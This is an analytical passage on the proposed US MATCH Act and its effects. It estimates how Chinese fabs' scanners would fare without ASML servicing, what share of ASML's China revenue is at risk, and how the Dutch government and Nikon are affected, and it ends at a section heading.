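The Dutch overlay limit of 2.4 nanometres is roughly the width of ten silicon atoms. Many things can disturb a scanner on that scale. The lens warms up as light passes through it, the moving stage that carries the wafer wears, and the temperature of the cooling water drifts. Engineers therefore print test wafers, measure the errors and correct the machine's settings. They also have to match the scanners to one another, because a wafer may pass through several of them.

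The software that controls many of these corrections also records faults. On-site engineers can usually fix a common fault by following a set procedure. For a rare one, they send the records to specialists at the toolmaker, who may have seen the same problem at a fab in Taiwan or Korea. Without that help, engineers at a Chinese fab would learn only from its own breakdowns.

Pumps, valves, seals and filters also wear out. An immersion scanner has a delicate assembly that holds a film of water under the lens, and a bubble or stray particle there can spoil the pattern.

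The light source needs the most regular replacement work. It is an excimer laser, which makes deep ultraviolet light by sending electrical pulses through a gas mixture that includes argon and fluorine. The fluorine corrodes the electrodes and the gas gradually becomes contaminated, so engineers have to refresh the gas and periodically replace the worn chamber. The lasers in immersion scanners typically fire about 6,000 pulses a second, so one that ran half the time would fire about 95 billion a year. At that rate the laser is certain to wear out, whereas a fab can hope that most other parts won't fail.

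According to ChinaTalk, an ASML engineer normally replaces the laser with one from an authorised supplier, such as Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. McGuire (2025) told Congress that access to allied components and servicing helps China maintain the advanced allied tools it already has. Few people seem to dispute this, but they disagree about how well China would manage without those components and servicing.

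### Would the scanners stop within a year?

In the most drastic estimate ChinaTalk reports, some experts suggest that all the advanced lithography and etching tools in China would be inoperable within a year without ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers. The estimate comes without names or a method, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. ChinaTalk does not accept it and expects Chinese fabs to keep running. Capstone more cautiously writes that limits on servicing could degrade the installed machines "over time".

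One reason is that most of the engineers are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field staff directly in China, and toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. ChinaTalk argues that if the toolmakers left, the same people could keep fixing the same machines, probably for better pay. The US government has little power over a Chinese engineer who takes a job at SMIC. But ASML also sends some specialists from the Netherlands or elsewhere for particular jobs, and those visits would end.

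This is a good reply to the idea of a sudden halt, but it covers only what engineers know. An ASML job advertisement quoted by ChinaTalk requires applicants to be eligible for access to technology controlled under US export rules. The manuals, diagnostic software and specialist advice that an engineer uses every day belong to the employer. A team that had changed employers could probably handle routine calibration well, but would find it much harder to fix a software fault that nobody in China had seen before. Because the bill counts training as servicing, a toolmaker could not train a covered fab's staff once the rules applied.

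ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem than people, but sees several ways around it. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, could supply light sources. Unauthorised suppliers, which sell copies of parts made from leaked designs, are common in the industry. Fabs can also stockpile spares before the rules take effect. Under the original timetable they would have at least 150 days after the bill became law, and they have had warning since April 2026.

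Each of these helps more with some parts than with others. A fab can store filters and seals for years, and a local workshop can copy many of them. Projection lenses are much harder to replace. ASML gets them from Zeiss in Germany, and they are among the most precise optical objects made. Lenses fail far less often than lasers, but a ruined one could put a scanner out of use for good. Lasers are harder to replace than filters and seals but easier than lenses. China has a supplier, RSLaser, but its lasers have to match the scanner's requirements for power, stability and wavelength purity, and it has to make enough of them for several hundred machines.

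ChinaTalk also finds the bill too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers after ASML's engineers left. The text seems clearer than that, since its ban on sending items to covered facilities would include a laser with American chips in its electronics. Enforcement is less certain, especially for Gigaphoton. BIS could supervise Cymer easily because it is headquartered in San Diego. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do no more than the minimum.

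Since October 2022, US rules have largely kept Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs, yet those fabs have expanded. Lin and colleagues estimate that Chinese spending on equipment for advanced logic rose from $3.5 billion in 2023 to $19.2 billion in 2025. If modern chipmaking tools always failed within a year of losing their makers' support, the fabs should have been in serious trouble by the end of 2023.

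A big weakness of this comparison is that throughout those years the fabs could still buy new etching machines from Tokyo Electron and get help with their scanners from ASML. The MATCH Act is meant to cut off these remaining suppliers, too. The episode is decent evidence that Chinese fabs can maintain etching and deposition tools by themselves for a while, but weak evidence that they can do the same for scanners, which have never lost their maker's support in this way.

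China's advanced chipmaking looks unlikely to stop completely within a year. A gradual decline in output is more plausible, at a rate that depends mostly on the supply of parts.

### A hundred scanners without support

A small calculation helps distinguish a freeze from a decline. Suppose a fab owner has 100 identical scanners, with a combined output of 100 while the toolmaker supports them. When support ends, the working machines lose some running time because local engineers take longer to calibrate and repair them. Each year, some machines also break down in ways that nobody available can fix.

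Let *u* be the share of working time lost, which drops once and then stays at the lower level. Let *f* be the share of the remaining scanners that fail for good each year. Output after *n* years is then:

100 × (1 − u) × (1 − f)ⁿ

The rates below are purely illustrative guesses.

| Assumption | Working time lost | Scanners lost each year | Output after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
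| Local engineers and stored parts deal with almost everything | 5% | 2% | 93 | 91 | 89 |
| Local engineers cope, but some parts run out | 20% | 10% | 72 | 65 | 58 |
| Nobody can repair most serious faults | 30% | 60% | 28 | 11 | 4 |

Lost working time lowers output once, after which it would hold steady, but unrepaired failures lower it again every year. With good local repairs, China's output would therefore be roughly frozen. If some parts ran out, output would drop sharply in the first year and then by another tenth each year. Even under the bleakest assumption, more than a quarter of output would remain after twelve months, so the experts ChinaTalk mentions must have had still higher failure rates in mind.

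Under the middle assumption, about 250 of the 343 machines that Chiu counts would still be running after three years, and they would do the work of 200. To keep the number at 343, Chinese fabs would need about 34 new scanners a year. The bill would stop them from importing any, so the progress of Chinese-made machines matters even if they are worse than ASML's.

Real fabs would not follow these curves exactly. A large stock of spares would delay the decline. Two years' worth of lasers, for example, might push the first serious losses into the third year. Fabs could also strip a broken scanner to repair others. If ten machines fail for ten different reasons, one of them may supply the parts to fix several of the rest. This works badly for lasers, because they wear out at a similar rate on every machine, so a stripped scanner's laser would be old too.

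The calculation also leaves out quality. A badly calibrated scanner can keep running but produce faulty chips. If the share of working chips on each wafer fell from 60% to 50%, the fab would lose another sixth of its saleable output, even if no machine broke down. Advanced chips would be affected first, because repeated patterning leaves the least room for error.

### Getting more from the same machines

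Yields can also rise, because engineers usually get better at a manufacturing process the longer they run it. This is the weakest point in Bernstein's argument as a claim about output. If SMIC raised the share of working chips from 50% to 60%, it would get 20% more working chips from the same number of scanners. That would roughly cancel three years of losses under the table's mildest assumption (1.2 × 89 is about 107), but would fall far short under the middle one.

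Fabs can also move scanners to more valuable work. Asia Times describes ASML's NXT:1980Fi as a machine for making chips from 16 down to 7 nanometres, so its owner could make fewer of the older chips and more of the newest. This would take more scanner hours per wafer, because the newest chips need repeated patterning. But the Chinese government might well accept a shortage of ordinary chips, some of which it could import, to get more AI chips.

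China could also improve its chips through better design. In May 2026 Huawei presented the Tau Scaling Law, a plan to improve chips by shortening signal delays instead of shrinking transistors. Lin, Ma and Cui (2026), in *China Semis*, another Bernstein report, considered this a clear roadmap for improving chip performance without EUV. The plan had yet to produce results, so their enthusiasm may prove premature. But their view is compatible with what Bernstein said about the bill in April. Although a limit on scanners restricts how many wafers China can process, and probably how fine the patterns on them can be, engineers can still design a better chip at the same level of detail.

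So "frozen at current levels" reasonably describes how many scanners China would have, at least until its own toolmakers can supply them. It describes the number of working chips less well, and hardly describes their performance at all.

### The five companies would not suffer equally

SMIC has the most to lose. It makes China's most advanced logic chips by patterning the same layer several times, which needs a lot of scanner time and precise calibration. The ban on supplying its older plants would also stop it from quietly passing parts and expertise from those plants to its advanced ones.

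Huawei designs AI chips and relies mainly on SMIC to make them. The Foundation for American Innovation cites reports that Huawei is producing 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR processors in 2026. If that output fell in line with the middle row of the table, it would be 540,000 after one year without support and about 437,000 after three. But SMIC could give Huawei's orders priority over other customers'. Huawei would then suffer mainly from slower growth rather than a drop in output.

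The ban on new scanners would affect CXMT sooner than the loss of servicing. DRAM makers need immersion scanners for their finest layers, and CXMT needs more machines for its new fabs. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the limits would take effect as the company was equipping its two fabs for 2027. It might have stockpiled enough scanners for one or both, but outsiders can only guess.

Losing scanners would probably hurt YMTC less. Manufacturers fit more memory into NAND flash largely by stacking more layers, which depends heavily on deposition and on etching deep holes. Chinese toolmakers have made good progress in both areas, and Lin and colleagues attribute most of local suppliers' 2025 gain to NAND. YMTC still needs scanners for its new fabs, and the original ban on cryogenic etching tools would hurt it too.

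Hua Hong mostly makes older types of chips, so it has little relevance to an argument about advanced ones. The original text of the MATCH Act included the company, which would have lost support for its ordinary machines as well. Local suppliers could fill some of that gap outside lithography. Lin and colleagues report that some new Chinese tools for older logic chips perform about as well as foreign ones and cost around 20% less.

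People in the Chinese industry do seem worried. Trivium China's *Why China’s chip industry fears the MATCH Act* (2026) reported that Zhang Peng, who works on policy at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, published an article on 20 June about why China's chip sector regards the bill as a major threat.

### What changes if servicing needs a licence

If the final law lets BIS license servicing, as reports in early December suggested, the claim that maintenance would freeze is a prediction about how BIS will use its discretion rather than a consequence of the law itself.

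BIS could still refuse nearly every licence application, but there is reason to expect some leniency. The administration has been reluctant to tighten controls, and ChinaTalk suggests it might use any discretion the law leaves it to help its own negotiations with Beijing. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, for example by allowing safety repairs and routine calibration but not upgrades that would improve a scanner's accuracy.

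Parts could matter more than any of this, because the House substitute still bans sending them to covered facilities. If BIS let engineers visit but blocked parts, working time might fall by only 5%, as in the mildest case above, while 10% of the scanners still failed for good each year. Output would fall from 100 to about 86 after one year, 77 after two and 69 after three. If BIS approved the parts as well, output would be 89 after three years. With these made-up numbers, allowing parts would add the output of 20 scanners out of every 100 by then, a larger effect than most coverage of "licensed servicing" suggests.

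The limit on new immersion scanners has been weakened much less. If China could get no new scanners but licences for service and parts were reasonably generous, it would keep roughly the lithography capacity it has, including any equipment in storage. The weaker version of the bill is therefore more likely to produce a literal freeze than the version Bernstein described in April, which would have led to a decline if BIS had enforced it strictly.

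## ASML

Every version of the MATCH Act would stop new immersion scanners from reaching Chinese-owned fabs, and ASML makes most of the world's immersion scanners. Whether the act also restricts servicing matters a great deal to the fabs but less to ASML's finances, because the company earns several times more in China from new machines than from servicing old ones.

### What ASML earns in China

ASML had total net sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report. New machines, which the company calls systems, brought in €24.5 billion. The other €8.2 billion was installed-base revenue, which comes from service and from upgrades to machines that customers already own ("field options").

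ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* reports that China accounted for 33% of system sales in 2025, down from 41% in 2024. That is about €8.1 billion of new machines. Many articles treat the 33% as a share of all revenue. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), for example, applies it to total revenue of €32.7 billion, which would put ASML's China business at €10.8 billion.

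Caixin Global (2026) gives China's share of revenue as 36% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, but the two percentages seem to have different bases. China's share of system sales was 41% in 2024, so the 36% is probably a share of total sales. If so, the two figures for 2024 also reveal roughly what ASML earned from servicing Chinese machines:

- 36% of total sales of €28.3 billion is about €10.2 billion.
- 41% of system sales of €21.8 billion is about €8.9 billion.
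- The difference, about €1.25 billion, is installed-base revenue from China.

Because the percentages are rounded, ASML's installed-base revenue from China that year could have been anywhere from €1.0 billion to €1.5 billion. China's share of all installed-base revenue was about 19%. If that share held in 2025, China brought in nearly €1.6 billion. But ASML attributes part of its growth in service sales to upgrades of EUV scanners, which China does not have, so revenue from China may have hardly grown. A middle estimate for 2025 is €1.4 billion.

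| 2025 | Worldwide | China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines | €24.5bn | €8.1bn | 33% |
| Service, parts and upgrades | €8.2bn | about €1.4bn | about 17% |
| Total | €32.7bn | about €9.5bn | about 29% |

Press figures close to 30% are therefore probably shares of total sales, and 33% is the share of new machines.

The distinction also affects the forecast for 2026. In January ASML projected that China would fall to about 20% of total sales, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. That share should be compared with 29%, because comparing it with 33% exaggerates the fall. ASML also raised its forecast for total sales from €34–39 billion in January to €44–45 billion by October, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the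 company still expected about 20% to come from China. Because total sales have grown so much, that share would be about €8.9 billion (20% of €44.5 billion), only slightly less than in 2025.

The quarterly results make the forecast of €8.9 billion in sales to China for 2026 look a little high. TrendForce puts China's share of system sales at 19% in the first quarter and 14% in the second. That is roughly €1.2 billion and €0.9 billion. Service added about €0.7 billion, bringing ASML's first-half sales to China to about €2.8 billion. To meet the forecast, ASML would need about €6 billion from China in the second half, or 23% of its expected sales for that period. Chinese fabs may be hurrying to take delivery before a ban. If China's share of total sales stayed at its first-half level, ASML's sales to China for the year would be nearer €7 billion.

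ASML has underestimated Chinese demand before. According to Caixin Global, the company forecast in July 2025 that China's share would be around 25% for that year. The actual share was higher on either basis. The estimates below use the €8.9 billion figure.

### From China sales to sales at risk

ASML's 2025 sales figures show which machines the bill could affect. According to *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits* (Roy, 2026), EUV made up 48% of system sales, immersion DUV 42%, three kinds of dry DUV scanner 7% combined, and measuring and inspection machines the remaining 3%.

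ASML does not sell EUV scanners in China, so the whole €8.1 billion came from the other categories. ASML's worldwide sales in those categories were about €12.7 billion, and China accounted for nearly two-thirds of them.

The next step is to subtract sales of dry scanners, because the bill bans them only at covered facilities. ASML's published totals do not show how many of these went to China. If Chinese customers bought non-EUV machines in the same proportions as everyone else, they spent about €6.5 billion on immersion scanners, €1.1 billion on dry ones and €0.5 billion on measuring and inspection machines. The immersion estimate is too high by at most about €0.9 billion, because even if China had bought every dry scanner and every measuring and inspection machine that ASML sold in 2025, it would still have spent about €5.6 billion on immersion scanners.

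Existing foreign-owned fabs in China could keep buying from ASML. Nobody outside ASML knows exactly how much of its Chinese revenue comes from companies such as Samsung and TSMC, so the calculation assumes 10%. Each additional ten percentage points would reduce the total at risk by another €0.65 billion.

*US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) describes current limits on ASML's immersion exports as partial, since only its more advanced models need a Dutch licence. The €6.5 billion includes sales of these models only where the Dutch government approved the export, because a refused scanner never became a sale. The bill would turn those approvals into refusals, so it would be a mistake to subtract these sales from the figure as already lost.

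| China, 2025 | Remove | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of new machines | | €8.1bn |
| EUV | 0 | €8.1bn |
| Dry DUV | €1.1bn | €7.0bn |
| Measuring and inspection machines | €0.5bn | €6.5bn |
| Immersion scanners for foreign-owned fabs | €0.6bn | €5.9bn |
| Models the Dutch already refuse to license | 0 | €5.9bn |

A ban on immersion scanners alone would have cost ASML about €5.9 billion in sales in 2025, or 18% of its total. This assumes the Dutch government would otherwise have kept approving those sales. If it tightened its own rules, ASML would lose some of them even without the bill.

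### Three versions of the loss

Under the bill, covered facilities would lose access to dry scanners and inspection machines as well as immersion scanners, and to some or all servicing. Much depends on the final text and on how BIS applies it, as three cases show.

The first scenario is the bill as introduced on 2 April. It assumes that covered facilities buy three-quarters of the dry scanners and inspection machines that go to Chinese-owned fabs, and that ASML loses all its service income from those fabs. The service assumption slightly overstates the loss, because ASML could still service dry scanners at fabs the bill does not cover.

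The other two cases follow the House substitute, which lists fewer companies, and assume that covered facilities buy half of those machines. In one, BIS approves most service work and related spare parts, so ASML loses only 20% of its service income from Chinese-owned fabs, mainly income from upgrades. In the other, BIS refuses most applications and ASML loses 80%. All these percentages are assumptions.

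| Case | Immersion scanners | Other machines | Service | Total, 2025 | Scaled to 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill as introduced | €5.9bn | €1.1bn | €1.3bn | €8.3bn | €7.8bn, or 17% of sales |
| Scanner ban, servicing licensed | €5.9bn | €0.7bn | €0.3bn | €6.9bn | €6.5bn, or 15% |
| Scanner ban, most service licences refused | €5.9bn | €0.7bn | €1.0bn | €7.6bn | €7.1bn, or 16% |

These losses are for a full year and don't account for any sales ASML might make to other customers instead. ASML would lose less in 2027. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 with a 150-day deadline, the controls would apply for at most seven months of 2027, and Chinese customers would have a strong reason to bring their orders forward.

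Generous licensing of servicing would save ASML around €0.7 billion a year compared with a strict policy, about a tenth of what it would lose under either policy. A Chinese fab might gain far more, because a missing laser can idle a scanner worth many times as much as the laser. Lobbying that won licensed servicing but left the scanner ban in place would therefore have helped ASML's Chinese customers more than ASML.

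*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) summarises the best-known estimate of the loss, from the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. It says the usual figure of $1–1.5 billion in lost service revenue could be far too low, with up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales at risk. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, $9 billion is €7.8 billion, which equals the loss from the original bill when scaled to 2026.

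The match may be a coincidence. IO+ describes the $9 billion as total Chinese sales, but 20% of ASML's latest guidance is about $10.2 billion. The newspaper may have used older guidance, since 20% of January's upper figure of €39 billion also comes to $9 billion. Or it may have used sales of new machines in 2025, which were about $9.3 billion. In either case, the figure is an upper limit, which assumes that ASML loses almost everything in China and cannot sell any of the machines elsewhere. The article's $1–1.5 billion for service is close to the €1.4 billion estimated above, so its two figures measure different things and do not conflict.

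In another estimate, which IO+'s November article attributes to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Servicing alone cannot account for this, because 14–15% of 2025 sales is at least €4.6 billion, more than half of ASML's worldwide service revenue. The percentages would fit the loss of most scanner sales to China much better, so either the attribution or the description is probably wrong.

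Profit would fall by a larger percentage than sales, because ASML would keep paying for research and administration. It expects a gross margin of about 56% in 2026, and ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) put research spending at €1.3 billion a quarter. With administration at about €0.3 billion a quarter, these figures imply operating income of around €18.5 billion for the year. Losing €7.8 billion of sales at the average margin would reduce that by about €4.4 billion, or 24%. JPMorgan analysts expected a much smaller effect, with earnings per share falling by up to 10%, according to the financial news site Parameter. They may have assumed that the law would be milder or that ASML would find other buyers.

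### Could other customers take the machines?

A ban would come at about the best time for ASML, because it cannot make machines fast enough to meet demand. The company expects its sales to grow by almost €12 billion in 2026, which is more than its entire China business. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that ASML's planned capacity falls short of customers' demand in both 2027 and 2028.

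The shortage includes immersion DUV scanners, the kind that China buys. ASML had planned to raise its capacity for both immersion DUV and standard EUV scanners by about 30% in 2027, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高* (2026), but by October it considered this too little. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) mentions a possible further 30% increase in 2028. Fabs that own EUV scanners still use immersion scanners for many less demanding layers, so the AI boom raises demand for both.

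If customers in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States are already waiting for immersion scanners, a ban on sales to China would mostly change who gets them. But ASML sold only about €3.8 billion of immersion scanners outside China in 2025. If it raised output by 30% from that year's level and sold none to China, other customers would have to buy €13.4 billion, about three and a half times as much. Demand has grown since 2025, but ASML has not published how much demand for immersion scanners is unmet.

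The loss in each case falls quickly as ASML resells more of the scanners:

| Case, at 2026 sales levels | No scanners resold | Half resold | All resold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill as introduced | €7.8bn | €5.0bn | €2.3bn |
| Scanner ban, servicing licensed | €6.5bn | €3.7bn | €1.0bn |
| Scanner ban, most service licences refused | €7.1bn | €4.3bn | €1.6bn |

Reselling half of the machines meant for China within a year or two seems plausible while the shortage lasts. ASML would then lose between 8% and 11% of its annual sales. Reselling all the machines would take an extraordinary boom. If demand for AI chips weakened, losing its Chinese customers would hurt ASML much more, since they have been buying heavily while other makers of ordinary chips held back.

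Dry scanners would be harder to sell elsewhere. ASML's annual report says that business in mainstream chips outside China remained weak in 2025 and that the company's sales of dry scanners fell. Service income would be the hardest to replace. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+, and *Lithography War*, a commentary on chip lithography, estimates 350 (@lithos_graphein, 2026). ASML could move some engineers to other countries, but it could not earn anything from scanners it was not allowed to service.

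Some of the Chinese sales might disappear even without the bill. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV scanners for three years of expansion. If so, two of ASML's largest potential customers could cut their orders in 2027. But Zhang reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says demand in China remains strong and that new fabs should support it in 2027 and beyond. ASML has an obvious reason to be optimistic, but it also sees its customers' order plans, and its recent forecasts for China were too low.

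### How American law reaches Veldhoven

ASML is a Dutch company that assembles its scanners in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government would normally control their export. But the US government has controlled some of these machines before, and it gave up its authority over two older immersion models in 2024 only when the Dutch government imposed its own licence requirement. The MATCH Act would use the same threat of US control on a larger scale.

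The chips in an ASML scanner are enough to bring it under an expanded Foreign Direct Product Rule. The scanner's laser is a more obvious American part. ASML bought the laser maker Cymer in 2013, but Cymer kept its headquarters in San Diego. Export controls depend on where a product comes from as well as who owns its maker.

Under the original bill's zero threshold for American content, one controlled part, such as a Cymer laser, would put a whole scanner under US jurisdiction. Even without claiming authority over the scanner, BIS could let Cymer export the laser only on condition that ASML did not put it in a machine bound for China.

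If Cymer ships a replacement laser from San Diego to a fab in Shanghai, the laser is a US export, and any country may control exports from its own territory. The Dutch objection to American rules that apply abroad therefore has little force here. This is a weak point in ASML's position on servicing, because lasers are the major parts that a scanner needs most regularly.

ASML could try to buy more lasers from Gigaphoton in Japan. That might remove one American component, but the scanners would still contain American chips, and Japan would be under the same pressure to adopt matching controls. Engineers would also have to qualify the new laser with each scanner model. Replacing every American part in such a complicated machine would take years, if ASML could do it at all.

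The penalties would probably lead ASML to obey the American rules, even if the Dutch government objected strongly. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from receiving American goods and technology. ASML's San Diego operation makes lasers for the DUV scanners ASML sells worldwide, as well as important parts of the EUV light source. A denial order would therefore endanger the 80% of sales that come from outside China.

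### ASML's case against the bill

ASML argues that the bill would defeat its own purpose. Dassen told reporters in October that passing it would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report that Zhang relays. A Chinese fab that can buy a proven ASML scanner has little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one. If the fab cannot buy from ASML, the local toolmaker gets a customer, money for research and, above all, a working fab in which to find and fix its machine's faults.

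According to IO+, critics of the bill also warn that if ASML stopped maintaining its scanners, their owners might take them apart, modify them and copy them. Owners can already do this, but a fab that depends on ASML's help has much to lose by dismantling a machine. With no prospect of repair, the scanner would be worth more as a source of parts and designs.

According to IO+, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee and supports the act, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that he expects China to use ASML's scanners to develop its own toolmakers, which would eventually take the market from foreign suppliers. On this view, China will replace ASML as soon as it can, with or without a ban, and selling it more scanners in the meantime only helps its chipmakers.

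Both arguments can be partly right. Beijing had strong reasons to fund a domestic scanner before April 2026, and it was already doing so. A ban would guarantee customers for that scanner, which could bring it into use sooner, but it would also deprive China of several years' worth of ASML scanners while its engineers developed their own. Which effect matters more depends on how far Chinese toolmakers have already progressed. Dassen's argument would be strongest if they were close to success and needed only regular customers, but in that case ASML would soon lose its Chinese sales anyway.

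Even a two- or three-year delay in the restrictions would be valuable to ASML, because each year of unrestricted immersion sales to Chinese-owned fabs is worth about €5.5 billion at 2026 levels.

### The Dutch government's objection

The Dutch government agrees with Washington about the security risks of chip exports more than its recent language suggests, but it objects to the United States setting rules for Dutch territory. The fullest statement of this position is in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), the trade minister's written answers to a member of parliament on 12 May. Sjoerdsma wrote that the Netherlands shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but that each country is responsible for its own export laws, so the cabinet opposes American rules that would apply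 there.

Sjoerdsma also objected to the kind of control the bill demands. Dutch licensing follows the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It does not single out countries, and officials consider each application on its merits. Requiring them to refuse every application for China conflicts with both principles. Sjoerdsma said that export control is not an export ban. He warned that such broad measures could significantly reduce Dutch chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position.

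This principled position is less neutral in practice. The licence decisions that matter commercially concern China, and the government keeps them confidential, so outsiders cannot check how far its refusals already match what Washington wants.

Sjoerdsma took the complaint to Washington in June, where he met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* quotes him as calling "cooperation by force" undesirable. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for AI. The Dutch government was trying to show that it would cooperate if the United States asked.

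Dutch criticism hardened in November as the bill moved towards inclusion in the defence package. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that measures reaching across borders were "unacceptable between partners". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. This somewhat overstates the effect of even the original bill, under which ASML could still sell to existing foreign-owned fabs and make some sales of dry scanners.

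The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports. By 5 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten had also announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

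The bill's sponsors reply that allies have a choice. According to Stanciuc's summary of their position, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to Dutch machines only if the Netherlands failed to match them within 150 days. Moolenaar adds that the two countries have the same security interest. Sterling reported when the bill appeared that its sponsors also want foreign toolmakers to face the restrictions that American ones already face.

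It would matter legally whether the Netherlands or the United States wrote the controls. Under Dutch controls, Dutch officials would decide on licences and Dutch courts could hear appeals, while under US controls ASML would have to apply to BIS. The Dutch could still object that they have little choice if the United States will impose the controls should they decline to adopt them.

### The precedent of the Soviet gas pipeline

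The Netherlands and the United States had a similar dispute in the early 1980s, when Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. It applied even to contracts they had already signed.

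The European Community protested that the American measures broke international law. France and Britain ordered companies on their territory to fulfil their contracts, and the US government responded with denial orders against several of them. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, refused to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union because of Reagan's order. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ruled that the American ban did not excuse the refusal and ordered the company to deliver. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, five months after extending them.

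The episode suggests that allies can make Washington back down if several of them resist together and are willing to give their own companies orders. Sjoerdsma appears to be seeking that kind of support. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) relays reports that Sjoerdsma was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

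But ASML would be in a much weaker position than the pipeline suppliers. Some of them already had the American parts they needed to finish the job, while ASML needs a continuous supply of lasers and other components for all its customers. Reagan could also reverse his own order, whereas the MATCH Act would be a statute, and formally reversing it would require Congress. The administration could still delay the law or enforce it half-heartedly.

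Minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he would not speculate about using any of them (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)*). One is the 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws. The EU could add the MATCH Act to that list. The EU used the statute when Washington restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not afford to lose the American market.

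A blocking order could make matters worse for ASML, which would have to break either European or American law. A European court also could not restore the supply of lasers if Washington cut it off. The EU's newer Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, avoids this problem because it targets the foreign government. It allows the EU to respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to its market. Using it against the United States would turn a dispute about scanners into a much larger trade dispute, and the Netherlands would need a qualified majority of EU governments to agree.

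## Nikon, Tokyo Electron and other Japanese suppliers

Nikon is the only company besides ASML that sells immersion scanners for volume chipmaking, so the country-wide ban would apply to it as directly as to ASML. But Nikon sold none in its last financial year, which ended in March 2026. Most of the Japanese revenue at risk belongs to Tokyo Electron, which does not make scanners.

### Nikon's handful of immersion scanners

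Nikon once had the largest share of the world's lithography market, but ASML overtook it and then became the only maker of EUV scanners, as FACTA's *凋落「ニコン」が縮小均衡路線／新製品で「オーク製作所」を狙い撃ち* (2026), a Japanese magazine article, recounts. In the year to March 2026 Nikon sold 22 new chip scanners in a market of about 570, according to results slides from Nikon (2026). That is 4% of the machines and probably a much smaller share of the money, because most of Nikon's were of the oldest and cheapest kind. Including refurbished machines, its sales were:

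| Year to March | Immersion ArF | Dry ArF | KrF | i-line and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 2024 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 | 46 |
| 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 28 |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 27 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 29 |

ArF, KrF and i-line scanners are named after their light sources. ArF scanners use 193-nanometre light from an argon fluoride laser. KrF and i-line scanners use longer wavelengths and print coarser patterns.

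The three immersion scanners in Nikon's May 2026 forecast may be sales postponed from the previous year. In August 2025 Nikon still expected to sell three by March 2026, according to its *2026年３月期 第１四半期決算関係データ〔IFRS〕* (2025). By November it had postponed those sales by a year and was negotiating to sell other scanners, according to its *Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025). The May forecast includes only three in total, so either the other deals had not closed or some of the postponed sales had fallen through.

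Nikon offers its NSR-S636E immersion scanner for a chip's most critical layers. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says that SMIC makes wide use of another Nikon model, the NSR-S631E, and of ASML's NXT:2000i class on its 7-nanometre lines. The claim is more plausible for ASML's machines than for Nikon's, since Nikon sold only 18 immersion scanners worldwide in the four years to March 2026. Digital Today, a Korean news site, says that China has bought most of its immersion scanners from ASML and some from Nikon. @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, writes that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's but that Nikon still cannot get them into advanced fabs.

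### How much Nikon could lose

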